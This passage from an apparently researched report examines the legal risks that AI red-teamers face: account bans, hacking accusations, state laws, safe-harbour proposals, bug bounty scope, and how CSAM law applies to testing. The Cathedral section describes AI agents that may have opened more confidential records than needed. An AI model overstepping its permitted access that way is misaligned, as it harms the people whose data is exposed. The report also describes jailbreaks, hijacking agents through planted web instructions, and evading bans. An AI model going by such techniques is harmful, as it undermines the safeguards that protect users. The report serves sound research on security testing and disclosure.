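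The paper's most detailed case is that of Reid Southen, an artist who found that Midjourney could produce images very similar to scenes from well-known films. Midjourney banned him after he first reported this. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too without refunding his subscriptions. It also changed its terms to threaten legal action or a permanent ban against anyone who used the service to try to violate intellectual property rights. Southen co-wrote the paper, so this account is not independent, but he had already published the details with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

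The ban cost Southen money, but he completed the research. The U.S. Copyright Office found no evidence that Midjourney had threatened him with a claim under Section 1201. His case shows that a developer can obstruct a test without going to court, but it gives little reason to expect a lawsuit.

Researchers testing jailbreak prompts on several chatbots left Baidu's Ernie out of their main experiment, partly because repeated failed attempts led to suspension. They ran only a small test on it. They did not report any trouble testing OpenAI's models, Bing's chatbot or Google's Bard.

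Testers also had little chance of learning why they had lost an account. Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers in early 2024. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcing their policies, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process. Anthropic, Meta and Cohere offered neither. A university researcher may need the same account for several projects, so losing it over one risky test can stop unrelated work.

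According to Longpre and colleagues, these risks changed what researchers studied and how they shared it. Some researchers waited for others to try a method first, then copied their precautions. Some chose milder attacks, or tested text when images would have revealed more. Others shared their findings only with close contacts. As a result of these choices, outside researchers would examine the most serious flaws the least.

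The evidence for this comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, all of whom had chosen to do safety research. The conversations left out people who gave up or never started, and so may understate how much research the rules prevent. They may also overstate it, because the authors were campaigning for developers to promise not to sue or suspend good-faith testers.

The Hacking Policy Council (2024), an industry group that supported a copyright exemption, told the Copyright Office that the many signatures on an open letter calling for protection showed a high likelihood of a chilling effect. The signatures show that many people are worried, but not how many of them dropped a project. The Register noted that nobody had given a specific example of research that Section 1201 had stopped. NTIA was more willing to accept researchers' own statements that the law deterred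 them.

The four-company account is from March 2024, and no later survey appears to have counted suspensions or legal threats. Researchers could improve on it fairly easily by asking a broad sample of people who study AI which tests they had considered, which they had abandoned, and whether they had feared a lawsuit, a ban or something else.

### OpenAI's accusation against the New York Times

The best-known accusation that someone hacked an AI model by prompting it came from a copyright case. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 and included examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles almost word for word. In February 2024 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the lawsuit. It alleged that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products, and that this took tens of thousands of attempts and deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms. The newspaper's lawyers replied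 that it had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying.

The accusation is weak evidence that legal risks to testers are real, though Longpre and colleagues cite it as a sign that they are. OpenAI used the word to argue that the examples were unrepresentative, and its legal arguments for dismissal concerned copyright and related claims. It does not appear to have sued the newspaper for hacking. The U.S. Copyright Office called the allegation vague and saw no clear link to Section 1201.

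The case continued despite the accusation. In April 2025 the judge allowed the main copyright claims to proceed, and by October 2026 the case had reached summary judgment, where a judge can decide claims without a trial. The Association of Research Libraries' *ARL Weekly News Roundup* (2026) describes the dispute at that stage as being about fair use. No court seems to have ruled on whether the newspaper's prompting was hacking. Still, a researcher without the newspaper's legal budget could reasonably find the accusation frightening, particularly if their test also needed thousands of attempts.

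### State AI laws

New state AI laws have not given testers the protection that federal law lacks. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, reviewed ten bills from seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks and report incidents. None creates a new offence or liability for researchers, but none gives them a safe harbour either.

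The review is mainly about people who use an AI model to test other systems, such as a consultant who asks a chatbot to help find flaws in a client's network. Disclose.io argues the bills could indirectly make this harder. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has another reason to refuse suspicious requests, and most of the bills give it no reason to check whether the client authorised the work. Disclose.io presents this as an inference, and notes that developers were refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills.

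The bills' thresholds are far above the harm an ordinary test could cause. California's law and those modelled on it concern events with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But a developer has to restrict the abilities that might lead to such a disaster before one happens. Someone testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack sends the same requests that its filters are meant to catch, and may lose their account.

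Connecticut's law comes closest to addressing the problem. It defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that damages data or a system or makes them unavailable, so the definition excludes a consultant working with the client's permission. The developer can still refuse the consultant's requests or close the account, because the law does not require developers to treat authorised testing differently from misuse.

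## How much protection does a company's own promise give?

A company's promise not to sue protects a tester only from that company, and only while the tester follows the company's rules. Companies wrote most of these promises for people who look for security flaws. Anthropic's main promise does not cover jailbreaks, and OpenAI admits testers to some jailbreak research through private programmes. None of the current programmes compared below includes a promise to keep a tester's account open.

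### The 2024 proposal, clause by clause

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers make one promise about lawsuits and another about accounts. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for such protection, according to Stanford HAI. The table lists each clause of the draft and its likely effect.

| Clause | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| **Legal safe harbour** | |
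| The company will not bring or threaten legal action over good-faith research that follows its disclosure policy | Covers warning letters as well as lawsuits |
| It will make no DMCA claim for bypassing technical measures | Gives up the Section 1201 claim |
| It considers the research "authorized" under the CFAA and similar state laws | Defeats most claims of unauthorised access, and may help against a prosecutor |
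| It waives its terms of use and usage policies for this purpose only | Gives up the breach-of-contract claim |
| It will make known that the research was in good faith if somebody else sues | Gives the tester supporting evidence but no money |
| **Technical safe harbour** | |
| The company will make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise researchers' accounts | Leaves room for mistakes by automated filters |
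| It will not limit research because the results may harm its interests | Protects critical findings |
| It will run an access programme with independent, transparent and timely review | Lets testers get approval beforehand |
| It will offer a transparent appeal to anyone whose account it restricts | Gives a suspended tester someone to persuade |
| It will reinstate accounts that it penalised for good-faith research | Corrects the mistake, though the tester has lost time |

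The company makes a firm promise not to sue researchers, but it promises only reasonable efforts to avoid suspending their accounts. Lawyers decide whether to bring each lawsuit, while software can suspend an account within seconds without identifying the user. The company therefore could not honestly promise that a researcher's account would never be suspended.

In return, testers must test only the systems the company lists, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They must not violate anyone's privacy, disrupt the service, destroy data or make the product worse for other users. If a flaw exposes someone else's data, they must stop testing, report it immediately and delete every copy of the data.

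Longpre and colleagues took these duties from security research, and the duties fit some AI tests better than others. A tester who sees another customer's file knows when to stop, but the draft has no matching duty for a tester who obtains working instructions for a dangerous virus. A developer that adopted the draft would need to add one.

### Who judges good faith

In early 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider the most important condition of a legal safe harbour to be that companies give up this power. A company that keeps it can revoke a researcher's access or pursue a legal claim whenever it dislikes the research. A tester is most likely to need the company's promise after publishing something that embarrasses the company, which is also when the company has the strongest motive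 to decide that the tester acted in bad faith.

In the bug bounty policy it published on 7 May 2026, Anthropic still says it will "generally presume" that people who follow its guidelines are acting in good faith, but it also decides whether they followed them. American courts usually expect a company to use this kind of discretion honestly, so Anthropic probably could not invent a reason to withdraw protection. But a tester might have to go to court to prove that it had, and a safe harbour is supposed to prevent that expense.

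HackerOne recommends that the company and the researcher try to agree on whether the work was in good faith and, if they cannot, look to best practices and standards. It names no arbitrator, so an unresolved dispute could still end in court. The court would then ask whether the research met a common standard, which gives the tester a better chance than if it asked whether the company sincerely disapproved.

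Longpre and colleagues also prefer to judge conduct after a test instead of choosing testers beforehand. They take this idea from a 2022 proposal by Abdo and colleagues for social media research, which bases protection on what researchers do rather than who they are. Anyone may begin research, but they must be able to justify their conduct later, in court if necessary.

The main argument for this approach is that a company choosing its own testers can favour friendly ones. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's access programmes. Some applicants never received a reply. A backlog of applications could explain part of this.

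Because testers' conduct is judged afterwards, they cannot be certain of protection when they start. They can reduce the uncertainty by writing a plan, keeping a log of their prompts and reporting flaws quickly.

To protect researchers' accounts, the proposal allows researchers to be approved in advance, as long as the developer does not control the approval. A university or non-profit could approve researchers and give them access through its own API keys, the codes that identify who is using a model. The developer could trace misuse to the organisation, which would be responsible for it. The University of Michigan has already acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement would achieve less if developers accepted only a few partners or left out their critics.

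### Misusers who pose as researchers

Developers worry that a safe harbour would give criminals an excuse. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can easily claim to be red teaming. Longpre and colleagues reply that the promise would protect only people who obey the law and the disclosure rules. Someone who used a jailbreak to attack a hospital would fail both conditions, so the developer could still sue them.

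This answers the worry about lawsuits well, because they come after the event. It is less convincing for account suspensions, which developers use partly to prevent harm. Longpre and colleagues accept that developers may need to review exemptions in advance, or at least when a researcher appeals against a suspension.

An appeals process can work badly even with careful reviewers. Suppose a developer suspends 10,000 accounts for jailbreaking, of which 100 belong to researchers, and everyone appeals. The reviewers recognise 95% of the researchers and mistake 2% of the others for researchers, so they reinstate 95 researchers and 198 misusers. If only one in ten misusers appeals, they reinstate about 20 misusers instead. These figures are invented, but they show that the result depends heavily on how many misusers are willing to pose as researchers.

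Developers can make impersonation harder by asking testers to identify themselves before they start. Anthropic requires bounty hunters to register with an email address from HackerOne and to add their HackerOne username to each request. This would not stop a determined impostor, but it would let the company connect suspicious requests to a known person.

Identifying testers does less to prevent the misuse of dangerous knowledge. A tester who intends harm could report a jailbreak promptly, claim to have deleted the answers and keep a copy. Vetting testers in advance is therefore easier to justify for biological weapons than for stereotypes or bad medical advice, where another harmful answer gives the tester little power to hurt anyone.

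### HackerOne's standard wording

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne launched a safe harbour for AI research that companies on its platform can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). The *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers tests for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is broader than the security flaws covered by the Justice Department's charging policy.

The department also protects only people who access a computer "solely" for good-faith research. HackerOne left that word out, which may help an academic who also hopes to publish the results. The tester must still design the work to avoid harm and use the results primarily to make the system or its users safer. Demanding payment for findings, taking sensitive data or copying the system to build a competitor may forfeit protection.

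A company that adopts the statement agrees not to sue good-faith researchers, including for bypassing its technical protections, and not to report them. The promise not to report, which the 2024 draft lacks, could matter because prosecutors often learn of an intrusion from the company affected. The company also exempts the research from its terms of service "on a limited basis". It will support a researcher sued by someone else only if the researcher asks.

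The statement has no clause on account suspensions. A suspended tester could argue that the company had waived the rule it was enforcing, but the company has not promised an appeal or the return of the account.

The promise also applies to research "reported to us while this program is active". Someone who sends 500 prompts, finds nothing and reports nothing may therefore not be covered, so a careful tester would send a short report anyway.

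A company can adopt the wording without opening its models to testing, because adoption does not change which systems its programme covers. Once a company has turned the setting on, it has to ask HackerOne's staff to turn it off, which is only a small obstacle to withdrawing the promise.

HackerOne sells bounty programmes, so it benefits when more companies invite outsiders to test their systems. CyberScoop reported at the launch that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control over outside research. Anthropic runs its bounty on HackerOne's platform, but its May 2026 policy contains its own safe harbour wording.

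### What developers currently allow

OpenAI and Anthropic each run separate programmes for different kinds of flaw. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round the model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. OpenAI has a public safety bounty and a private biology bounty, which it opened to applicants with an existing ChatGPT account (OpenAI, 2026).

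| Programme | Flaws covered | Promise to protect accounts | Publication | Harms in scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security bounty | Security only | None | After Anthropic confirms in writing | None; excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations |
| Anthropic, model safety bounty | Safety, by application | None | Only with Anthropic's permission | Detailed answers to a set of biological questions |
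| OpenAI, safety bounty | Safety and abuse | None in the announcement | No rule in the announcement | Harmful or hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls |
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Safety, by application | None in the announcement | Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement | A predefined biosafety challenge |

Google also directs most safety problems away from its main programme. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and finds that Google's AI programme accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack that the company defines. Google sends complaints about harmful content to separate channels. The programme allows public disclosure.

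When the 2024 proposal appeared, Meta's legal protection covered only security research. Cohere, a smaller developer, allowed "intentional stress testing" and adversarial attacks if the tester disclosed flaws properly, but it made no explicit legal promise, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute.

OpenAI changed its policy after seeing an early draft of the proposal, adding "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" to its safe harbour. This is the clearest evidence that the campaign had an effect. In its July 2024 bounty rules, OpenAI refused to pay for jailbreaks because it could not fix them like ordinary bugs, but it still promised safe harbour to people who studied such problems under its policy.

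That promise may no longer protect a tester, because OpenAI's current usage policy forbids unsolicited safety testing. The 2024 rules overrode conflicting agreements, but a tester would need to check that the same clause still applies.

Anthropic's security bounty excludes jailbreaks, though the company welcomes reports of them by email. But its usage policy forbids looking for jailbreaks without prior authorisation. A user who finds one by accident has little to worry about, but a researcher who searches for them deliberately cannot treat the invitation to report as permission.

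The programmes also differ over how long a tester must wait before publishing. In 2024 OpenAI aimed to authorise publication within 90 days of receiving a report. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation, and sets no deadline for giving it. A tester who hears nothing from Anthropic for a year and then publishes could lose the safe harbour, even though a 90-day wait is common elsewhere.

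### Harm lists as the boundary of permission

A harm list in a bounty shows testers where to look and can also determine which tests the company has invited. Under the 2024 proposal, testers could investigate anything the usage policy forbids ordinary customers to do. Existing bounties usually invite a much narrower range of tests.

OpenAI's public safety bounty lists ways of evading account suspensions and bans among the problems it covers. OpenAI may therefore pay a tester for returning after a ban, which is one of the riskiest things a tester can do outside the programme. The bounty does not cover getting ChatGPT to use rude language or to repeat information that anyone could find with a search engine.

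The biology bounties define what is permitted even more precisely, by listing questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) asked testers to find one prompt that, in a new chat, would make GPT-5 answer ten biological and chemical safety questions without triggering moderation. The GPT-5.5 programme used five biosafety questions. A chemical-weapon test might have fitted the first programme but appears to fall outside the second.

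This precision helps both sides, because the developer knows which requests to expect and an accepted tester can show that a disturbing prompt was part of the challenge. But under a closed list, testers have no authorisation to search for harms that nobody has thought of. OpenAI partly addresses this in its public safety bounty. It considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and it can take specific steps to fix them, but testers learn whether such a flaw qualifies only after finding it.

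Another rule in the public bounty has the same problem. If a tester hides instructions in a web page to hijack another user's AI agent, the attack must work at least half the time to qualify. If an attack works 60% of the time and the tester tries it ten times, there is about a 17% chance that it will succeed fewer than five times and appear not to qualify. The rule is reasonable for deciding what to pay, but poor for deciding whether the tester had permission, because nobody can know the success rate before running the test.

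A list that grants permission should describe what testers may attempt and let the result determine the reward. It should also state whether "out of scope" means that a test is forbidden or only that the company will not pay for it. OpenAI's 2024 rules made this distinction for jailbreaks.

### Cathedral's test of Anthropic

A case from October 2026 shows how these terms can work in a dispute. Former members of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body in the second Trump administration, founded Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools to the US government and businesses. Cathedral used AI agents to look for flaws at Anthropic under the company's bug bounty program. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours.

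凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Washington Post, gives the most detailed account of both sides. In its draft report, Cathedral described gaining access to Anthropic's meeting notes, pay and job-offer details, and internal messages about advanced models. It argued that ordinary business software could endanger even the most advanced organisations, and that American companies should treat the result as a warning.

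Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some customers' business contacts and basic account records. They had not reached customers' conversations with its models, the code of its AI systems or the model weights. According to Anthropic, Cathedral had tried for several days to break into the company's own software without success before turning to the third-party tools. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day.

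Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the threat to national security, not fully following the bounty rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with best practice. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the Post. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better.

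Anthropic's reported complaint does not identify the rule that Cathedral broke, but it could be one of several in the company's policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes systems that a third party owns or operates, even if they appear under an Anthropic web address. The 2026 bounty policy is less clear, because it offers a discretionary $100 for flaws that third parties fix through Anthropic. This suggests the company expected some reports about suppliers' software.

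Both policies tell testers to do no more than necessary to prove that a flaw exists, and not to keep any data. Whether Cathedral complied depends on what its agents did after they first saw confidential information. Cathedral may have stopped in time if one step exposed everything at once, but the agents probably went too far if they opened salary records and then continued to the internal messages. An agent can open many files before the person supervising it notices, so anyone using agents for this work should program them to stop at the first confidential record.

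Under the wording of its own promise, Anthropic decides whether Cathedral acted in good faith. Both have an interest in the answer, because the test embarrassed Anthropic and Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack. A neutral reviewer could compare Cathedral's logs with Anthropic's. The reviewer might well agree with Anthropic, but other researchers would have more reason to trust the decision.

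Anthropic does not appear to have sued Cathedral, so the dispute is not evidence that the safe harbour failed, although a public accusation of rule-breaking might still harm a smaller research group. HackerOne's AI wording protects research on AI systems, so it would probably not have helped Cathedral, which used AI agents to test ordinary business software.

### Third parties, prosecutors and later changes

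Even a generous promise would not have stopped the software supplier from making its own claim against Cathedral. HackerOne acknowledges that a company adopting its wording cannot authorise tests of other companies' AI systems, and that the wording does not bind those companies.

This limit affects many ordinary AI products. Suppose a retailer builds a shopping assistant on another company's model and promises not to sue people who test it. A tester's jailbreak prompts go through the retailer's website to the model developer, which may treat them as misuse and suspend the retailer's access. The retailer should therefore get the developer's agreement before inviting anyone to test.

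A company's promise does not bind prosecutors, which matters most when a test involves illegal content. Longpre and colleagues therefore recommend that governments issue clear guidance and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbours for such testing. They suggest that reliable protection from criminal charges may require legislation.

A company can also change its promise. Anthropic may publish a new policy at any time, though the old one still covers flaws that a tester disclosed before the change. If a tester finds a flaw before the change but reports it afterwards, the new policy seems to apply. HackerOne recommends protecting good-faith research by default, without waiting for a report, which would close this gap.

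Testers should keep a dated copy of the policy they relied on. If the company later sued them for unauthorised access, it would have to explain why it had publicly described the same access as authorised.

### Flaws that affect several developers

A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, so one company's promise is too narrow even if the company keeps it. "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough", a 2025 paper, proposed a system for reporting such flaws to everyone affected. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), the proposal has three parts: a standard report form with rules for good-faith testing, legal and technical safe harbours, and a centre that would pass reports between developers and track how they responded.

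Shayne Longpre, one of the paper's lead authors, complained that people either emailed the developer about a flaw and heard nothing back, or posted the flaw on social media to shame the company. Neither approach guarantees a fix, and posting a working jailbreak also gives it to people who would misuse it.

The 2026 survey by Longpre and colleagues found that reporting remained disorganised. Of the 12 systems they studied, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations, but only three accepted anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

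The researchers also built FLARE-AI, a free tool that produces a single report and can send it to several recipients. Only six fields are required. Users indicate whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves CSAM, in which case the tool directs them to the proper authorities. They can create and download a report without the tool storing it. Forty-nine experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, advised on the design.

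Security researchers tried early versions of the tool with real flaws they had found, and the team fixed several problems the researchers noticed. The team has not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. The tool also gives testers no legal protection. A tester who sends a report to five developers gives each one a written account of how the tester broke its terms, and some of the five may not have promised testers any protection. Reporting anonymously helps, but a developer could search its records for the prompts in the report and find the account that sent them.

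Despite these proposals, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers still have no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks. Software security has a public catalogue that gives each known flaw a CVE number, so that everyone can refer to the same problem. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks and other safety flaws from its policy on assigning these numbers.

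Confidentiality agreements can make it harder for researchers to warn other companies about shared flaws. Anthropic promises in its security bounty never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organisations, but its model safety bounty requires a non-disclosure agreement. Participants may not reveal any jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed the flaw. A participant whose prompt also works on a competitor's model therefore appears to need Anthropic's permission before warning the competitor.

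Participants in that programme get free access to the latest model and its safeguards, and can work on requests that would otherwise break the usage policy. In exchange, they may disclose publicly only that the programme exists and that they take part. This secrecy has a good purpose, because publishing a working method for extracting biological information could help an attacker. But the rule also covers jailbreaks that no longer work, which pose much less danger and could teach other researchers something.

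Contracted evaluators may face a similar trade-off. A developer can show them internal records that no outsider would otherwise see, then require them to remove confidential passages before they publish. The evaluators may reach a better-informed conclusion, but readers cannot check the parts that depend on the removed evidence.

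## Is it a crime to generate child abuse imagery in a test?

Deliberately making an AI model produce a realistic sexual image of a child is usually a crime in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, even if the only purpose is to test the model. A developer's permission does not make it lawful. The US Constitution protects some images that involve no real child, but this is of little practical use to a tester. The United Kingdom created a defence for authorised testers in 2026.

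Most harmful outputs hurt nobody if they never leave the test. In *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt say CSAM is different because it does harm as soon as it exists. The US Supreme Court accepts a version of this argument for images of real children but rejects it for images of imaginary ones, and much of the complexity of American law in this area comes from that distinction.

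### Images of real children, and images that look real

Section 2252A of the federal criminal code prohibits knowingly possessing, receiving or distributing "child pornography", the term federal statutes still use. The definition covers sexually explicit photographs and videos of real minors, and innocent pictures of an identifiable child that someone has altered to make them sexual. It also covers computer-generated images that are "indistinguishable from" images of a real minor, meaning that an ordinary viewer would think the child was real. Drawings and cartoons do not count as indistinguishable.

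A good motive is not a defence. *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, a legal analysis by Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn (2024), describes knowing possession of photographic CSAM as "tantamount to a strict liability offense". Once prosecutors prove that the defendant knowingly had the image, the defendant has little left to argue.

*Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) set the constitutional limit. In 1996 Congress had banned any image that "appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The Supreme Court had already allowed bans on material made with real children, because producing and circulating it harms them. In *Ashcroft* it held that this reasoning did not extend to images made without any child, and it struck down the 1996 wording.

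The government also defended the ban by arguing that abusers could use virtual images to groom children, that the images encouraged abuse and sustained the market for real material, and that they made it harder to prosecute people for real material. The Court rejected all of these arguments. As a result, an image that involves no real child is protected speech unless it is obscene.

Congress responded in 2003 by replacing "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from". Pfefferkorn finds it hard to see a meaningful difference, and as of early 2024 knew of no court opinion on whether the new wording was constitutional. A tester who generated a photorealistic but non-obscene image of an imaginary child would therefore have a good constitutional argument, but would have to make it as a criminal defendant.

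The tester might also be wrong about facts that determine whether an image is legal. Pfefferkorn concludes that the government can ban an AI-generated image if the model's training data included real abuse imagery. Outsiders usually cannot find out what a closed model was trained on. A model could also give a seemingly imaginary child a real child's face. Whether a test is legal may therefore depend on the image it produces, which the tester cannot see in advance.

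### The obscenity statute

Congress passed a second law in 2003 in case the courts struck down the new definition. Section 1466A prohibits producing, receiving, distributing or possessing an obscene image of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, even if the minor does not exist. Unlike the "indistinguishable" definition, it includes drawings. In *Eddie Scott Seaton v. United States of America*, Hall and Carpenter (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction of a man who, by their account, had a hand-drawn cartoon on his computer that showed no real or real-looking person.

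Courts decide what is obscene with a three-part test from *Miller v. California* (1973). An image is obscene if:

- the average person, applying community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient", or unhealthy, interest in sex
- it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way
- as a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value

A tester might argue that an image made for safety research has scientific value. The argument is weak if the court looks at the image alone, since a picture produced in a test looks the same as one produced by an abuser. It is somewhat stronger if the court treats the whole research record as the "work", but relying on that without a ruling would be unwise.

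Prosecutors have rarely used Section 1466A. In December 2023 Pfefferkorn found 138 federal cases citing it and 7,475 citing Section 2252A. She suggests that the obscenity test may make Section 1466A harder to use. Producing or distributing an image in violation of it still carries five to 20 years in prison.

Both statutes concern images and video, so a sexual story written by a chatbot falls outside them. General obscenity laws can still apply if someone distributes the story. Even so, testing a text-only chatbot carries much less legal risk than testing an image generator.

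### United States v. Anderegg

The leading case on AI-generated images is the prosecution of Steven Anderegg, a software engineer from Wisconsin. Prosecutors allege that he used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on his own laptop to make hundreds of sexual images of children, and that he sent some to a minor on Instagram. They charged him under Section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and separately with transferring such material to someone under 16. The government concedes that the images do not depict a real child.

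The trial judge dismissed the possession charge and kept the other three. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed on 25 August 2026. Judge Lee (2026), in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, explained that two Supreme Court decisions controlled the outcome. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects the possession of obscene material in a person's own home. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) made an exception for images of real children, but *Free Speech Coalition* had rejected the government's reasons for treating images of imaginary children the same way.

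The government tried to distinguish *Stanley* by arguing that the case involved interstate commerce, because Anderegg had downloaded the software from the internet. The court answered that the charge still punished him for what he possessed at home. The government also argued that *Stanley* covered only obscene images of adults, but the court found that the ruling depended on where the material was, not on what it showed.

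The decision may not last, because the judges had misgivings about applying a 2002 precedent to current technology, and two of the three wrote separately to ask for guidance from the Supreme Court. Their opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), notes that a major training dataset contained hundreds of CSAM images. If developers train models on such images, demand for AI-generated material might increase demand for real CSAM, which would revive the concern behind *Osborne*. The government had not made this argument, so the court could not rule on it.

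Calvert (2026) also argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law. Until it does, the ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

### Producing, keeping and sharing a test output

The table summarises how federal law probably treats an image that a tester deliberately generates.

| What the image shows | Producing it | Keeping it | Sharing it |
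|---|---|---|---|
| An identifiable real child | A crime in practice, because the maker also possesses it | A crime, even at home | A crime |
| An imaginary child, obscene | A crime | A crime, except at home under *Anderegg* | A crime |
| An imaginary child, realistic but not obscene | Probably protected | Banned by Section 2252A, but the ban is probably unconstitutional | Banned by Section 2252A, but the ban is probably unconstitutional |

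*Anderegg* helps testers very little. A tester has to produce an image before keeping it, and the production charge against Anderegg still stands. The ruling protects possession at home, so it would not cover an employee in an office or a researcher in a university laboratory.

This protection may not even cover a tester who works at home on a hosted model. Anderegg generated the images on his own machine, whereas a hosted model sends them over the internet. The Supreme Court has held that people have no right to import or transport obscene material, even for private use, and Section 1466A also prohibits receiving it.

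Sharing the output is the greatest problem for anyone who wants the flaw fixed. Red teamers ordinarily prove a flaw by sending the developer the harmful output, but sending CSAM could count as distribution. Both statutes also punish attempts, so a tester who clearly tried to obtain such an image could be liable even if the model refused.

Testers who come across an image by accident face less legal risk, because the offences require knowledge. Both statutes also contain an affirmative defence to possession for someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them, or reported them to a law enforcement agency and gave it access. The defendant must not have let anyone outside law enforcement see them.

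That defence suits a person who sees one unexpected image, but not automated testing. If a tester generates 10,000 images to check a nudity filter and one in 1,000 is unlawful, the test produces about ten unlawful images, which is too many for the defence to apply. The defence also applies only to possession charges.

### The duty to report

Section 2258A requires online service providers to report apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they know about it. NCMEC is a non-profit that receives reports through a national reporting line, the CyberTipline, and makes them available to law enforcement. Providers do not have to search for CSAM, and private individuals have no duty to report under this law. The Technology Coalition advises its members that they must report illegal content from red teaming or model training, as well as from users.

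Anderegg's case began with such a report in October 2023, when Meta told NCMEC about an image in an Instagram message and noted that it seemed to be computer-generated. Investigators linked the account to Anderegg and searched his home and devices.

An outside tester could set off the same process. A developer that finds a customer's account has generated CSAM must report it, even if the developer would have welcomed the test or has adopted HackerOne's promise not to report good-faith researchers. The developer must also preserve the reported material for a year, so it may have to keep an image that the tester was obliged to destroy.

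The police may not realise that the image came from a test, or even from a model. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a summary of a study based partly on 52 interviews, finds that mainstream platforms report CSAM without systematically checking whether AI produced it, leaving NCMEC and the police to work this out. According to Pfefferkorn's *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, the reporting system was already receiving more than 30 million reports a year by early 2024.

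Better labels on reports would help. Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (2025) describes a bill that would fine platforms $50,000 to $250,000 for knowingly omitting from a report that an image was AI-generated, if that information was reasonably available. The Technology Coalition has created a reporting template that explains when content came from red teaming and that there is no typical suspect or victim. The template works for a company reporting its own tests but does little for an uninvited tester, whose requests look to the company like any other customer's.

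### British and German law

Gullon-Scott (2026) points out in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that Judge Lee worked within constitutional rules that have no real counterpart in the United Kingdom. A British tester therefore could not rely on the right in *Stanley* to keep an image at home.

In England and Wales, the main law before the 2026 Act was the Protection of Children Act 1978. It prohibits making or distributing an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child. A pseudo-photograph is an image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made, so a photorealistic AI image qualifies even if no real child was involved. "Indecent" is a lower threshold than "obscene". Separate offences cover possession of these images and of non-photographic ones such as cartoons.

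The defences were a poor fit for testing. Someone charged with possessing or distributing an image could argue that they had a legitimate reason, but this defence did not apply to making one. English courts have interpreted "making" to include downloading a copy. The maximum sentence for making an image is ten years, compared with five for possession.

The 1978 Act allowed a person to make an image if this was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A tester could have argued that fixing a model prevents crime. But the tester would have had to prove that making the image was necessary, and a prosecutor could have replied that a lawful substitute would have been enough. A large company would have been unwise to build a testing programme on such an uncertain argument.

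German law differs mainly in that only individuals can be criminally liable. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) analyses hypothetical cases in which a user deliberately generates realistic CSAM. Two prosecutors from Bavaria's cybercrime office and two legal scholars led the legal analysis. A case against a developer would target the person legally responsible for the company.

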